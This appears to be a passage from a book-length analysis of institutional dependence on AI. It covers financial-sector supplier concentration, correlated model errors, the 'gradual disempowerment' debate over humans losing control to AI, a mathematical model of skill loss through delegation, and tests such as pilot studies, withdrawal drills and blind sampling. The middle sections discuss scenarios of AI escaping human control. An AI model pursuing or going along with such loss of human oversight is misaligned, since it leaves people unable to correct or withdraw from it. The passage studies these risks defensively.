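In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board listed dependence on a few suppliers among the main ways that AI could threaten the financial system. The Board was also concerned that firms using similar models would behave alike. Its follow-up report in October 2025 examined how authorities could monitor these risks, and found that most authorities were at an early stage of doing so. They relied heavily on occasional surveys, and their figures were hard to compare.

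In a 2024 survey, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that a third of British financial firms' AI uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% two years earlier. When firms named the suppliers of their models, the top three made up 44% of the answers, up from 18% in 2022. Nearly half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. Regulators can use market shares like these to decide where to look for dependence, but the shares don't prove it, because a firm may be able to replace a popular supplier in a week.

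DORA's registers should give better information than a survey, as long as firms know who their suppliers' suppliers are. If five banks each buy fraud-detection software from a different company, but all five companies use the same language model, the banks all depend on that model, though none of them chose to. A regulator can see this only if each bank has listed the model's developer.

The register has space for subcontractors, but a bank needs to list them only if they effectively underpin a service that supports a critical or important function. The bank also has to learn about them from a supplier that may not want to disclose them. The European authorities drafted a rule requiring firms to monitor the whole chain of subcontractors, but the European Commission rejected it in early 2025 because it went beyond what the law allowed. The data may also be patchy. In a 2024 trial run with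 about 1,000 firms, only 6.5% of the registers passed every quality check, although many of the others had only a few errors.

### Plans that nobody has used

A bank can truthfully record in the register that it has an exit plan even if it has only written the plan and never tried it. The register has a column for the date of the supplier's last audit, but none for the date of the plan's last test. DORA doesn't define sufficient testing either, so a bank could satisfy a lenient supervisor by discussing the plan in a meeting. The discussion would still be useful, because someone might notice that the named alternative no longer exists, but it would not show whether employees could still read 2,000 payslips a week.

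A failure in 2023 partly tested how well brokers could work without an outside supplier. On 31 January criminals attacked ION, whose ordinary software processes trades in futures and other derivatives, and 42 of its clients lost the service. Some brokers went back to processing trades by hand. Markets stayed open, so the brokers evidently had some fallback capacity, but not enough to do everything on time. The US derivatives regulator had to postpone its weekly report on traders' positions for several weeks because firms couldn't supply accurate data. A broker could have learned much of this in advance by working without ION for a day.

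### Failing together

Even a tested exit plan can fail if others use theirs on the same day. Suppose ten banks each send 100,000 requests an hour to one AI supplier, and all plan to switch to the same competitor, which has room for another 300,000 requests an hour. Each bank could rehearse the switch successfully on its own, but if the first supplier failed, only three could move. A supervisor who examined the plans one at a time would approve all ten. Investors who planned to sell a bond as soon as an agency downgraded it made the same mistake, because they assumed someone else would be free to buy.

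A shared model can also do harm without ever going offline. Say that 20 lenders each forecast the share of borrowers who will default, and that each forecast is typically wrong by 2 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, those that are too optimistic largely offset those that are too gloomy, and the average forecast is typically wrong by only about 0.45 points. If the lenders use the same model, much less cancels out. For *N* lenders whose individual errors have a standard deviation of *σ*, and whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the standard deviation of the average error is

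*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*).

With a correlation of 0.8, the average forecast of the 20 lenders is typically wrong by 1.8 points, or four times as much. With 200 lenders, the error would still be about 1.79 points. The whole market would then lend too much, or too little, at the same time.

DORA offers little protection here, because banks' exit plans are meant for a supplier that stops working. This model would keep giving prompt and plausible answers, so no bank would have a reason to use its plan. Two lenders with the same model may still reach different decisions, because they give it different data and instructions and set their own lending limits. The correlation between their decisions might therefore be 0.8 or 0.2. A regulator could measure it by giving many lenders the same invented loan applications and comparing the results.

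### AI stress tests

Banks already undergo *stress tests*, in which a regulator describes a hypothetical recession and each bank calculates whether its capital would cover the losses. In a January 2026 report, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests specific to AI, though it can't order them to do so.

In a simple version, each firm would explain how much of its work it could still do a day after the most widely used model became unavailable. In a harder version, the model would have been scoring fraud wrongly for a month, and each firm would have to explain how it would find out. A firm that checks few of the model's results might have no convincing answer.

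For either version, the regulator would need to compare the firms' answers with one another. The Bank of England did this for a market shock in an exercise that ended in 2024. It asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would react to the same crisis. Some funds planned to borrow more from banks, but the banks didn't intend to lend them all they wanted. A similar exercise for AI could add up the extra capacity that firms expect from each second-choice supplier, then ask that supplier how much it has.

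## The argument that a whole society could lose the ability to withdraw

In most of the cases described so far, an organisation that had to stop using an automated system could get help from elsewhere. The accounting firm hired consultants, England's exam regulator had teachers' grades to use instead, and the Pentagon bought other companies' models. A whole society that depended on AI might have no outside source of help.

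Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary adoption of AI could leave a society unable to withdraw from it, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. By disempowerment they mean that people can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them. The paper makes six claims about the economy, culture and the state. For the question of withdrawal, these reduce to four premises: competition rewards delegation, delegation removes the human participation that kept institutions responsive, good performance hides the loss, and eventually a society loses more by withdrawing than by carrying on. The paper argues for the first three at length but only touches on the fourth.

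### Competition rewards delegation

Suppose two insurers each handle a million claims a year with the same AI. One pays people £10 a claim to review every decision, and the other doesn't. The second saves £10 million a year, so it can charge lower premiums. If customers can't see the difference in quality, the first insurer will lose business until it drops the reviews too. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure throughout the economy, and between states that compete in defence and technology. They also expect firms to stop training people for work that AI might take over later, as the Swiss recruiters planned to do.

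People may face this competition well before AI can work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI. Such a team could win because it is faster or cheaper, even if its work reflects human values less well.

The fullest criticism is *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. It questions whether the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete so hard that they lost power themselves. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and they could ask AI advisers where their rivalry was heading. Governments can also regulate companies. If the law required every insurer to review its decisions, no insurer would gain by skipping the reviews.

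Kulveit and colleagues accept that such rules could help, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. The forum notes also contain a reply to their own objection. Before making a deal, each country would want to check that the other's AI would keep to it, but both might refuse inspection for fear of giving away their technology.

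Governments have so far managed to restrict particular uses and suppliers. The EU required every bank to plan how to leave its important suppliers, so no bank could gain an advantage by refusing to plan. The Pentagon stopped using Claude during a war but moved most of the work to other models, so this doesn't show a state choosing to use less AI than its rivals.

### Institutions that no longer need people

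People influence institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott. They also influence them because institutions need their work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order.

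A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending will eventually lose revenue if it lets the schools decline. If 80% came from taxes on AI companies' profits instead, bad schools would reduce its revenue very little. Citizens could still vote the government out, but Kulveit and colleagues think elections would matter less once the state could run its offices and security forces without its citizens. They compare such a state with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

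The comparison supports the premise only in part. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. A state's need for its citizens may matter a great deal in building responsive institutions and less in keeping them. But Norway still needs people to staff its ministries and police, so its example can't show what would happen if AI did those jobs too.

The forum notes object that people would still own things. Wages might disappear, but the owners of the companies and machines would receive the income from AI and decide what to buy. The result would be extreme inequality, with a small group of people still in charge. The author guesses that if AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, a world where nobody had power would be about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that did not do what people wanted.

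David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, replied with historical examples in an interview with Wiblin. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they missed out on most of the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. These examples show that owners can lose power gradually and in plain sight. But they lost it to other people, such as factory owners and members of parliament, so the examples don't show that humans could lose power altogether.

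In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He points out that one person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but societies hardly ever unite like that. He expects AI systems in different countries, with many different owners, to keep each other in check, and he finds no real argument in the paper that they would collude against people. The paper's argument does not depend on collusion, though, since the two insurers never have to speak to each other. Cowen's better point is that AI may become cheap enough for many people to own, which would spread the income and the bargaining power more widely.

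In a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argues that his critics keep passing the problem from one institution to another. They answer that the state will redistribute money if the economy no longer needs people, and that democratic culture will restrain the state if it no longer needs them either. Each answer is reasonable alone, but it relies on an institution that faces the same pressure. Redistribution also makes citizens depend for their income on a state that no longer depends on them for taxes.

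To avoid this, the forum notes suggest that the state give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year. A later government could still confiscate the capital, but would have to take it from every voter at once.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as a train passenger chooses a destination without driving the train. The comparison works as long as the passenger can get off. If only a small group of owners could stop the system, and they were profiting from it, everyone else could be unable to withdraw, even if humans were still formally in charge.

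### Good results can hide the loss

An economy could grow, crime could fall and public services could improve while people had less and less say in how the economy worked. Output figures would not show this loss, because they measure how much a country produces, not who decides what to produce. The invented office's monthly report left out the same kind of loss on a smaller scale.

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes how *capability masking* leads to a real loss of capability. AI produces work that looks as good as a person's, and managers conclude that they no longer need the skill behind it. They hire fewer people and rely more on outside suppliers. Hidden problems then build up as the remaining staff have more output to check, experienced people leave, and fewer beginners learn the job. When many firms do the same, a whole profession may have too few people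 who can diagnose an unfamiliar failure.

Rohde's paper has no new data and draws on other people's studies. One is a randomised trial that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran in 2025 with experienced programmers working on their own large projects. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is probably out of date. The mistaken belief is the more useful result here, because managers who relied on their staff's impressions would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

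Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, go further in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They argue that the design of AI systems erodes civic institutions such as the courts, universities and the free press. In their view, these institutions stay legitimate and adapt to change because the people inside them develop expertise, take responsibility for decisions and challenge one another. They say AI weakens that expertise, cuts short decision-making and isolates people from each other.

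Suppose three appeal judges each ask the same model to summarise a case before they meet. The summaries agree, so the meeting lasts ten minutes, and nobody raises the argument that might have led to a dissent. The judgment is on time and may well be correct, but there is no dissent to help later judges recognise a mistake in the law. An accuracy test would not detect this kind of harm, so Hartzog and Silbey's argument is hard to dismiss by pointing to better models.

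However, the evidence doesn't support such a general claim about how AI is designed. In the maths trial described earlier, whether students learned less depended on the tool's design. Robodebt also shows that officials can escape accountability using a calculation as simple as division. Hartzog and Silbey argue convincingly that AI can damage institutions in these ways, but less convincingly that it will do so however people build and use it.

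A more general objection to the third premise is that a gradual problem gives people time. The forum notes argue that people will understand the risk much better once it begins, and can then use more powerful AI to help deal with it. The Polish endoscopy study partly supports this, because it found a fall in detection within months.

But hospitals could see that fall only because they were already counting adenomas. Nobody keeps a similar count of how often appeal judges change each other's minds. Noticing a problem may not be enough to fix it, as the years of public complaints about Robodebt showed. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken the institutions that would have to respond.

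### When it costs more to leave

Suppose a country's courts use AI to draft their judgments, and this does £100 million of harm a year. In the second year, the courts could go back to human drafting for £300 million, because most of their former clerks would still be available. After 15 years it would cost £3 billion, because the courts would have to train a new generation of clerks. A government that looks ten years ahead would compare either sum with £1 billion of harm, so it would withdraw in the second year but not after 15, although the annual harm is the same. The system could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. This is Collingridge's problem of rising costs, applied to a whole branch of government.

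Part of that cost comes from *capability debris*, which is what *AI Debris* calls lost skills that don't return by themselves. The test is whether staff could do the original task competently today without the system. The paper distinguishes these lost skills from two other kinds of debris. *Procedural debris* is a way of working that still assumes the system's output exists, such as a form with a box for a risk score that nobody calculates any more. *Data debris* is the system's old judgements, which stay in the files as if they were facts and could lead an organisation to make bad decisions even after retraining everyone.

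Capability masking happens while a system is running, and capability debris is what people find after they remove the system. Evidence of capability debris is still scarce. *AI Debris* illustrates it with Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, but acknowledges that no independent account shows how three years with the tool affected the company's recruiters. The accounting firm is a better-documented example.

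Even a very high cost does not make withdrawal impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Retraining the courts for £3 billion would be expensive, but countries have paid far more to rebuild after wars. Staying with a system because leaving is expensive can also be sensible, and almost everyone does this with electricity.

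Kulveit and colleagues could reply that institutions would have to withdraw together. If lawyers use AI to file ten times as many cases, the courts can't go back to human drafting unless the lawyers cut back too, and the lawyers won't do that while their opponents still use AI. This makes withdrawal much harder than it seems when institutions are considered one at a time. But the need to coordinate doesn't prove that coordination is impossible. Kulveit and colleagues warn that recovery could become impossible but do not estimate when that might happen or how hard withdrawal would be before then. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest.

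### A model with a threshold

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to argue that there is such a point of no return. The model has two variables, which change over time. *H* is people's capability at a task, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and *D* is the share of the work they delegate to AI. The AI's own capability, *K*, stays fixed. The first equation describes how people learn and forget:

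d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first term describes learning, which happens at a rate *α* and only through the share of work people still do themselves, 1 − *D*. People learn faster if they already know something, and more slowly as they approach full competence. The small number *ε* lets someone with no skill begin to learn. The second term describes forgetting, which happens at a rate *β* and speeds up as people delegate more.

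The second equation describes delegation:

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*²(1 − *D*)

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and *γ* sets how strongly they respond. They also copy each other, and *δ* sets the strength of that social pressure.

Park and colleagues' baseline values are 0.05 for *α*, 0.03 for *β*, 0.01 for *ε*, and 0.5 for both *γ* and *δ*. Because *γ* and *δ* are equal, delegation falls only if *H* is greater than *K* + *D*. Their simulations start with *H* at about 0.8 and *D* at about 0.1. If *K* is 0.7, *K* + *D* is also about 0.8, so delegation is level at first. But people are still learning, so *H* soon rises above 0.8 and delegation begins to fall. If *K* is 0.9, *H* would have to be greater than 1 for delegation to fall, which is impossible. Delegation can then only grow, and capability eventually collapses.

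The equations thus have two stable outcomes. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose the skill. To find the value of *K* at which the outcome changes from one to the other, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who varied at random, and ran the simulation 50 times for each value.

| AI capability (*K*) | Average human capability at the end |
|---|---|
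| below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Capability falls most steeply at a *K* of about 0.85, which they call the critical threshold, *K**. They named the paradox after a result in ecology, where more food can destabilise a population of predators and prey. In their model, a better AI likewise leaves people worse off if they have to work without it.

The threshold depends on people's habits as well as on the AI, so a society can't work out its threshold from the capability of the latest model alone. In the equations, people who start by delegating 5% of their work can keep their skills alongside a more capable AI than people who start by delegating 10%.

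### Recovery and practice in the model

Park and colleagues describe the loss as practically irreversible, and claim that a society that delegated for ten years would need centuries of practice to recover. Their own equation doesn't support this. If people with no skill stop using AI entirely, *D* is 0 and the first equation has an exact solution. The time they take to reach a capability of *H* is

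*t* = ln[(*H* + *ε*) / (*ε*(1 − *H*))] / (*α*(1 + *ε*)).

With the baseline values, people regain half of full capability after about 92 units of time. The paper gives 78 units in its analysis of recovery times but about 2,000 in its supplement. The larger figure matches 1/(*αε*), which assumes that people keep learning as slowly as they did at the start, but in the model they learn faster as their skill returns.

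Recovery is still slow. Under full delegation, people lose half their skill in about 23 units of time, and regaining half of it from nothing takes four times as long, about 92 units. If the unit is a week, that is less than two years, about as long as the accounting firm took. If it is a month, recovery takes nearly eight years.

This calculation assumes that everyone stays away from AI for the whole period. If AI is available, people who have lost their skill have a strong reason to use it again, because it is much better than they are. In the model, it is mainly this incentive that keeps them dependent, since they could relearn the skill if they kept practising. The courts and lawyers could likewise all withdraw if each could trust the others to do so.

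Park and colleagues also simulated rules that make people do a fixed share of their work without AI, with *K* at 0.9.

| Share of work done without AI | Human capability at the end | Compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|
| no rule | 0.159 | |
| 10% | 0.218 | +37% |
| 20% | 0.305 | +92% |
| 30% | 0.418 | +163% |
| 40% | 0.528 | +232% |

The paper's main result is that doing 20% of tasks without AI, the equivalent of one day a week, preserves 92% more capability than having no such rule. But capability without the rule is very low, so even with it, people who start at a skill level of 0.8 lose more than 60% of their skill. People without the rule also get some practice, because the AI fails at random 5% of the time. In a separate set of simulations, capability was 2.7 times as high when the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time as when it never failed. This fits the accounting firm's experience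 with a program that rarely failed.

The 20% figure is also hard to derive from the equations. At the baseline rates of learning and forgetting, people must do more than *β*/(*α* + *β*), or 37.5%, of the work themselves to maintain a substantial level of skill. If they always do 20%, their capability in the first equation falls below 0.01, far lower than 0.305. The difference probably comes from a setting called scope, the share of tasks that AI can do, which is 0.7 in the simulations but does not appear in either equation. The right amount of practice depends on this setting and on how fast people learn and forget, so this paper alone does not justify a hospital adopting the 20% figure.

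### What the model takes from data

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate from four areas of research, using one result from each.

| Area | Observed loss | Fitted forgetting rate (*β*) |
|---|---|---|
| School maths with GPT-4 | 17% after 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy with AI | 21% after 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Finding the way with GPS | 30% over 36 months | 0.010 per month |
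| Flying with autopilot | 38% over about 240 months | 0.002 per month |

The paper acknowledges that these matches don't test its model, since a model with an adjustable rate can always match a single result. Some of the results are also poor measures of forgetting. The students were learning new material, so they may never have had the skill they appeared to lose. The colonoscopy figure comes from the Polish study, whose winter patients may have had fewer adenomas. For pilots, the paper treats a 38% failure rate on some simulator tasks as a 38% loss of skill.

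Park and colleagues ran a broader test on maths scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The learning equation fits the 102 scores closely (*R*² = 0.946) with only three parameters shared by all the countries. But they used internet adoption to represent delegation, and nearly all the scores date from before modern chatbots. They accept that the results are consistent with their model but don't prove that technology caused the decline.

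Nobody has fitted the second equation to data, though it determines how people take up AI and so produces the collapse. Park and colleagues chose their own values for the strength of social pressure and the scope of AI. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model.

The paper estimates *K* by dividing a model's scores on four exams and coding tests by those of human experts. By this measure GPT-3.5 scored 0.57, and GPT-4 passed the threshold in March 2023 with 0.86. But even when a model can pass a law exam, a benefits office can't delegate claims to it until the office has bought a system, had it approved and changed how its staff work. The equations don't include these steps.

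The model also has a version with two skills, in which people spend all the time AI saves them on the second skill. This slightly raises their overall capability, but only while AI is bad at that skill. Once AI is good at both skills, people get worse at both. The decline follows from assuming that people always delegate what AI does well. Chess players, however, still train for years even though computers have beaten the best of them since the 1990s.

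### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best case for expecting slower and more manageable change. By "normal" they mean that people can stay in control of AI, and that its effects will depend on how organisations take it up. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

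They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and changing how people work. Invention can be fast, but changing how people work takes decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. A model's exam scores can therefore jump in a year without much change in what a tax office delegates to it.

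Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether competition favours careless delegation. Among self-driving car companies, for example, Waymo was relatively cautious and survived, while Uber and Cruise gave up after serious accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to consist increasingly of controlling AI, through audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs as well as direct review.

The example fits cars better than child protection, because competition rewards safety only when customers or regulators can tell which supplier is safe. Car crashes are visible, but a family that a model wrongly passes over may never learn of the mistake.

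Evidence on the speed of change is mixed. Large US agencies have given chatbots to their staff much faster than factories adopted electric motors. However, many of these employees could probably go back to drafting their own letters next week. Changes in staffing and workload would make them depend on the chatbots, but those changes happen more slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor take social harms seriously too, including inequality, loss of trust and the decline of the free press. They want to make institutions better able to recover from whatever goes wrong. They differ from Kulveit and colleagues mainly over how far delegation will go and how much time people will have to correct it.

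### Markets, bureaucracies and pencils

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, 2025) compares language models with older inventions that help people use what others know. The market price of wheat sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about it, and a bureaucracy sorts millions of different lives into categories that an official can process. A language model likewise summarises and recombines what a huge number of people have written. Each of these technologies leaves out a lot, and has sometimes done great harm as a result. But societies have learned to live with them by developing regulators, courts, newspapers and professional standards.

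On this view, people lost direct control of their institutions long ago. No one runs the world market in wheat, and a claimant arguing with a welfare office already faces a system that no individual designed. AI would add to an old problem that societies have some experience of managing.

Kulveit and colleagues can fairly reply that markets and bureaucracies are made up of people, who can object or refuse to cooperate. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who read a file could see that a debt made no sense. Markets and bureaucracies were tolerable partly because of people like her. The comparison with earlier bureaucracies is much less reassuring if an AI can do her whole job. If it does only part of the job, and someone still has to approve the debt, Farrell and colleagues are closer to the truth.

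Societies have also long depended safely on things that hardly anyone understands. Leonard Read argued in *I, Pencil* (1958) that no single person knows how to make a pencil, because it takes loggers, graphite miners, chemists and many others who never meet. Yet pencils are cheap and reliable. The fact that no one person understands all of a system is not by itself a good reason to worry about it.

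But somebody understands each stage of making a pencil, and anyone can tell when the pencil doesn't write. If one factory closes, others can supply the shops. Payroll software was harmless because it met the same conditions. A model that summarises court files might meet them too if judges regularly read some of the originals and could manage without the summaries. It would not meet them if judges never read the originals.

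### Which disagreements are empirical

Most of these disagreements are about facts, although it may take years to collect them.

| Question | Would support Kulveit and colleagues | Would support their critics |
|---|---|---|
| Does competition force firms to drop human control? | Firms that keep it lose customers even when their decisions are better | Customers and regulators reward firms that keep it |
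| Do states neglect people they no longer need? | Rights and services decline as revenue shifts from wages to AI profits | Established democracies stay responsive, as Norway has |
| Does skill collapse at a threshold? | Unaided performance drops suddenly as AI improves | It declines slowly or levels off |
| Does skill return after people stop using AI? | Recovery stalls even with practice | Staff recover within a few years |
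| Can rival states limit AI together? | They break agreements or can't verify them | They make an agreement and keep to it |

The fourth question has the most evidence so far, and that evidence favours the critics. The accountants recovered in about two years, and the Norwegian doctors showed no clear lasting loss. But both groups worked in places where other people still knew how to do the job. A country that stopped training accountants altogether would be a much harder test, but no country has done this.

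Other disagreements are about values. The forum notes argue that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that if AI did share their interests, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues would count much of that handover as a loss even if it made people's lives better. Suppose an AI ran the courts more fairly than judges ever had, but the country could no longer run them any other way. Citizens would have to decide how much it mattered that they couldn't go back, and research on the fairness of the judgments couldn't settle that for them.

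## Tests that reveal dependence before a failure

A single institution can switch off its AI on a small scale to find out what people can still do without it, though no country can do this for a month. Aviation has the longest record of such tests, although they involved conventional flight software, not modern AI. Pilots may have to take over from the automation at short notice, and researchers can switch it off in a flight simulator without endangering anyone.

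### What pilots forget

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at the thinking that instrument flying requires, such as remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was abnormal. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) describe this study in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* and ask whether the same thing happens to airline pilots, who fly regularly but leave much of the work to computers.

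Researchers tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown 17,844 hours on average. Each pilot's test lasted about five hours and took place at a simulated airport that most had never flown to. A second pilot, working for the researchers, followed the tested pilot's instructions but gave no advice.

Most of the pilots still flew well by hand. On arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude 10% of the time by hand and 2% on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows a pilot how to steer) switched off.

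Flying with some automation could be harder than flying with none. When pilots broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed their assigned speed 38% of the time if they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, compared with 6% of the time with both off.

The pilots did much worse when they navigated by older radio beacons without the flight computer. All but one could tune the beacon, but only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and climb-away without a significant error. Four didn't set the final course printed on their chart. Three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing.

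Casner and colleagues also made three instruments fail, and secretly disabled the warnings that would normally tell the pilots.

| Failed instrument | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Made a serious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% (wrong altitude) |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% (wrong heading) |
| All airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% (set off the stall warning) |

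Nearly everyone noticed each fault, but many still followed the faulty instrument. When the stall warning sounded, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half the pilots triggered the warning four or more times. An office that relies on its staff to notice software errors should also find out how they respond when they do.

The researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots might keep these skills by closely following what the computer does, but a correlation among 16 people is weak evidence for that. The study shows what the pilots couldn't do, but not how much skill they had lost, because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers.

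Other evidence on flying by hand is less reassuring. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach without automatic guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school. A 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study, cited in the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), scored pilots on a five-point scale where the official standard was 4. They averaged 3.2 on take-offs and 2.4 on holding patterns.

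### Do airlines let pilots practise?

In *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), it suggested that pilots should sometimes fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and perhaps the entire flight. It advised against quotas for manual flying, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported them.

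The US requires some simulator training, including flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, which caused Casner's pilots so much trouble. It only recommends practice on ordinary flights. Europe's regulator, EASA, takes the same approach, and the first page of its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) states that its recommendations are not mandatory.

Three years after the FAA's first alert, the Office of Inspector General found that the agency had not determined whether pilots were flying by hand more often. It had no way to measure this. The FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90% of flight time.

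Many pilots say their employers discourage them from practising manual flying. IATA, the airlines' trade association, surveyed 5,650 pilots for its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020). Only 36% of those who answered the question said their airline supported manual flying without limits. The figure was 57% in Europe and 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. The pilots who replied may not be typical. Airlines record data from every flight, and some pilots said they avoided flying by hand because they feared punishment if the data showed a deviation.

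Five years later, a smaller survey of just over 20 airlines found the same fear. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that 30% of the airlines' training managers and chief pilots admitted they knew little about how well their pilots could fly by hand.

Practice probably helps, but these studies don't prove it. Long-haul pilots may differ from short-haul pilots in other ways, and nobody randomly assigned pilots to practise more. In Casner's study, pilots whose airlines gave them practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. The researchers suspect this is because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures. If so, an institution that repeats one drill every year may learn only that its staff have become good at that drill.

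### Withdrawal tests

An office can test itself without a simulator by running a withdrawal test, a planned period when some staff work without the system. Managers should set the required standard and time limit beforehand, since otherwise they may accept whatever the staff achieve. They then choose staff and cases at random, and count how many cases the staff finish and how many of those meet the standard.

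The system can keep running for everyone who isn't taking part in the test. At the Polish colonoscopy centres, for example, doctors worked with the detection tool on some days and without it on others. The main drawback is the extra staff time needed to do by hand what the software does in seconds.

A test can easily make the institution look better prepared than it is. Staff who know the date can prepare for it, and people can work unusually hard for a week but not for six months. If only two people in a team of ten work by hand during the test, they can ask the other eight for help, but in a real failure all ten would need help at once. A short test may also miss work done only once a year. The accountants who lost their fixed-asset program might have coped well in an ordinary week and still not known how to prepare the annual tax report.

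One test measures what staff can do now, and a second test six months later would show whether their skills are declining. Several more would show whether the decline is steady or speeding up, which the researchers at the accounting firm could not determine from interviews.

### Drills without warning

A surprise drill tests both whether people can start working without the system and how well they work after that. Hospitals hold *downtime* exercises to prepare for losing their electronic patient record systems, which are ordinary database software. An organiser might tell one ward, without warning, that the records are unavailable. Nurses look for the paper forms, read each patient's medicines from a backup copy, and telephone the laboratory for results. Observers time each step and write down what goes wrong. They may find that nobody knows the password for the backup computer. An announced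 test would probably miss this, because someone would have looked the password up the day before.

The drill takes up nurses' and observers' time, and afterwards someone has to type the paper notes into the electronic records. It can also delay a patient's treatment. To limit that risk, organisers tend to choose a quiet day and stop after an hour or two. A cyberattack, by contrast, can put records out of use for weeks. Still, even a short drill is better than leaving a plan untested. When the WannaCry malware locked computers across England's health service in May 2017, the government had a plan for such an attack but had not tested it with local hospitals.

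In another kind of drill, the system keeps working but gives a wrong answer. Airport security software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. A benefits office could add invented claims with known mistakes to its queue and count how many its officers catch. Unlike switching the system off, this drill can reveal automation bias, because the officers still have output to defer to. But the organisers can only plant mistakes they have thought of, and they must remove the invented claims before anyone pays them.

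### Blind checks of a random sample

To find mistakes nobody has anticipated, an institution has to check real cases. It picks them at random, and a person decides each one from the original documents without seeing the system's answer. Someone then compares the two answers, and a third person settles any disagreement.

Hiding the system's answer guards against automation bias, and drawing cases at random brings in those that the system failed to flag.

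An office that checks too few cases can easily miss a serious problem. If 1% of decisions are wrong and a reviewer checks 50 of them, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. At that error rate, an office that decides 1,000 cases a day makes ten mistakes a day, or 2,500 in a year of 250 working days.

| Cases checked | Chance of seeing no error if 1% are wrong | Highest error rate still plausible after seeing no error |
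|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 0.3% |

The last column uses the usual 95% confidence level. Finding no errors in 50 files therefore does not rule out an error rate of one in 20. Ruling out a lower error rate requires a larger sample. The figures are correct only if the reviewer catches every error.

The work is slow because each reviewer has to start from scratch, but it gives staff practice and shows how quickly and accurately they can work unaided.

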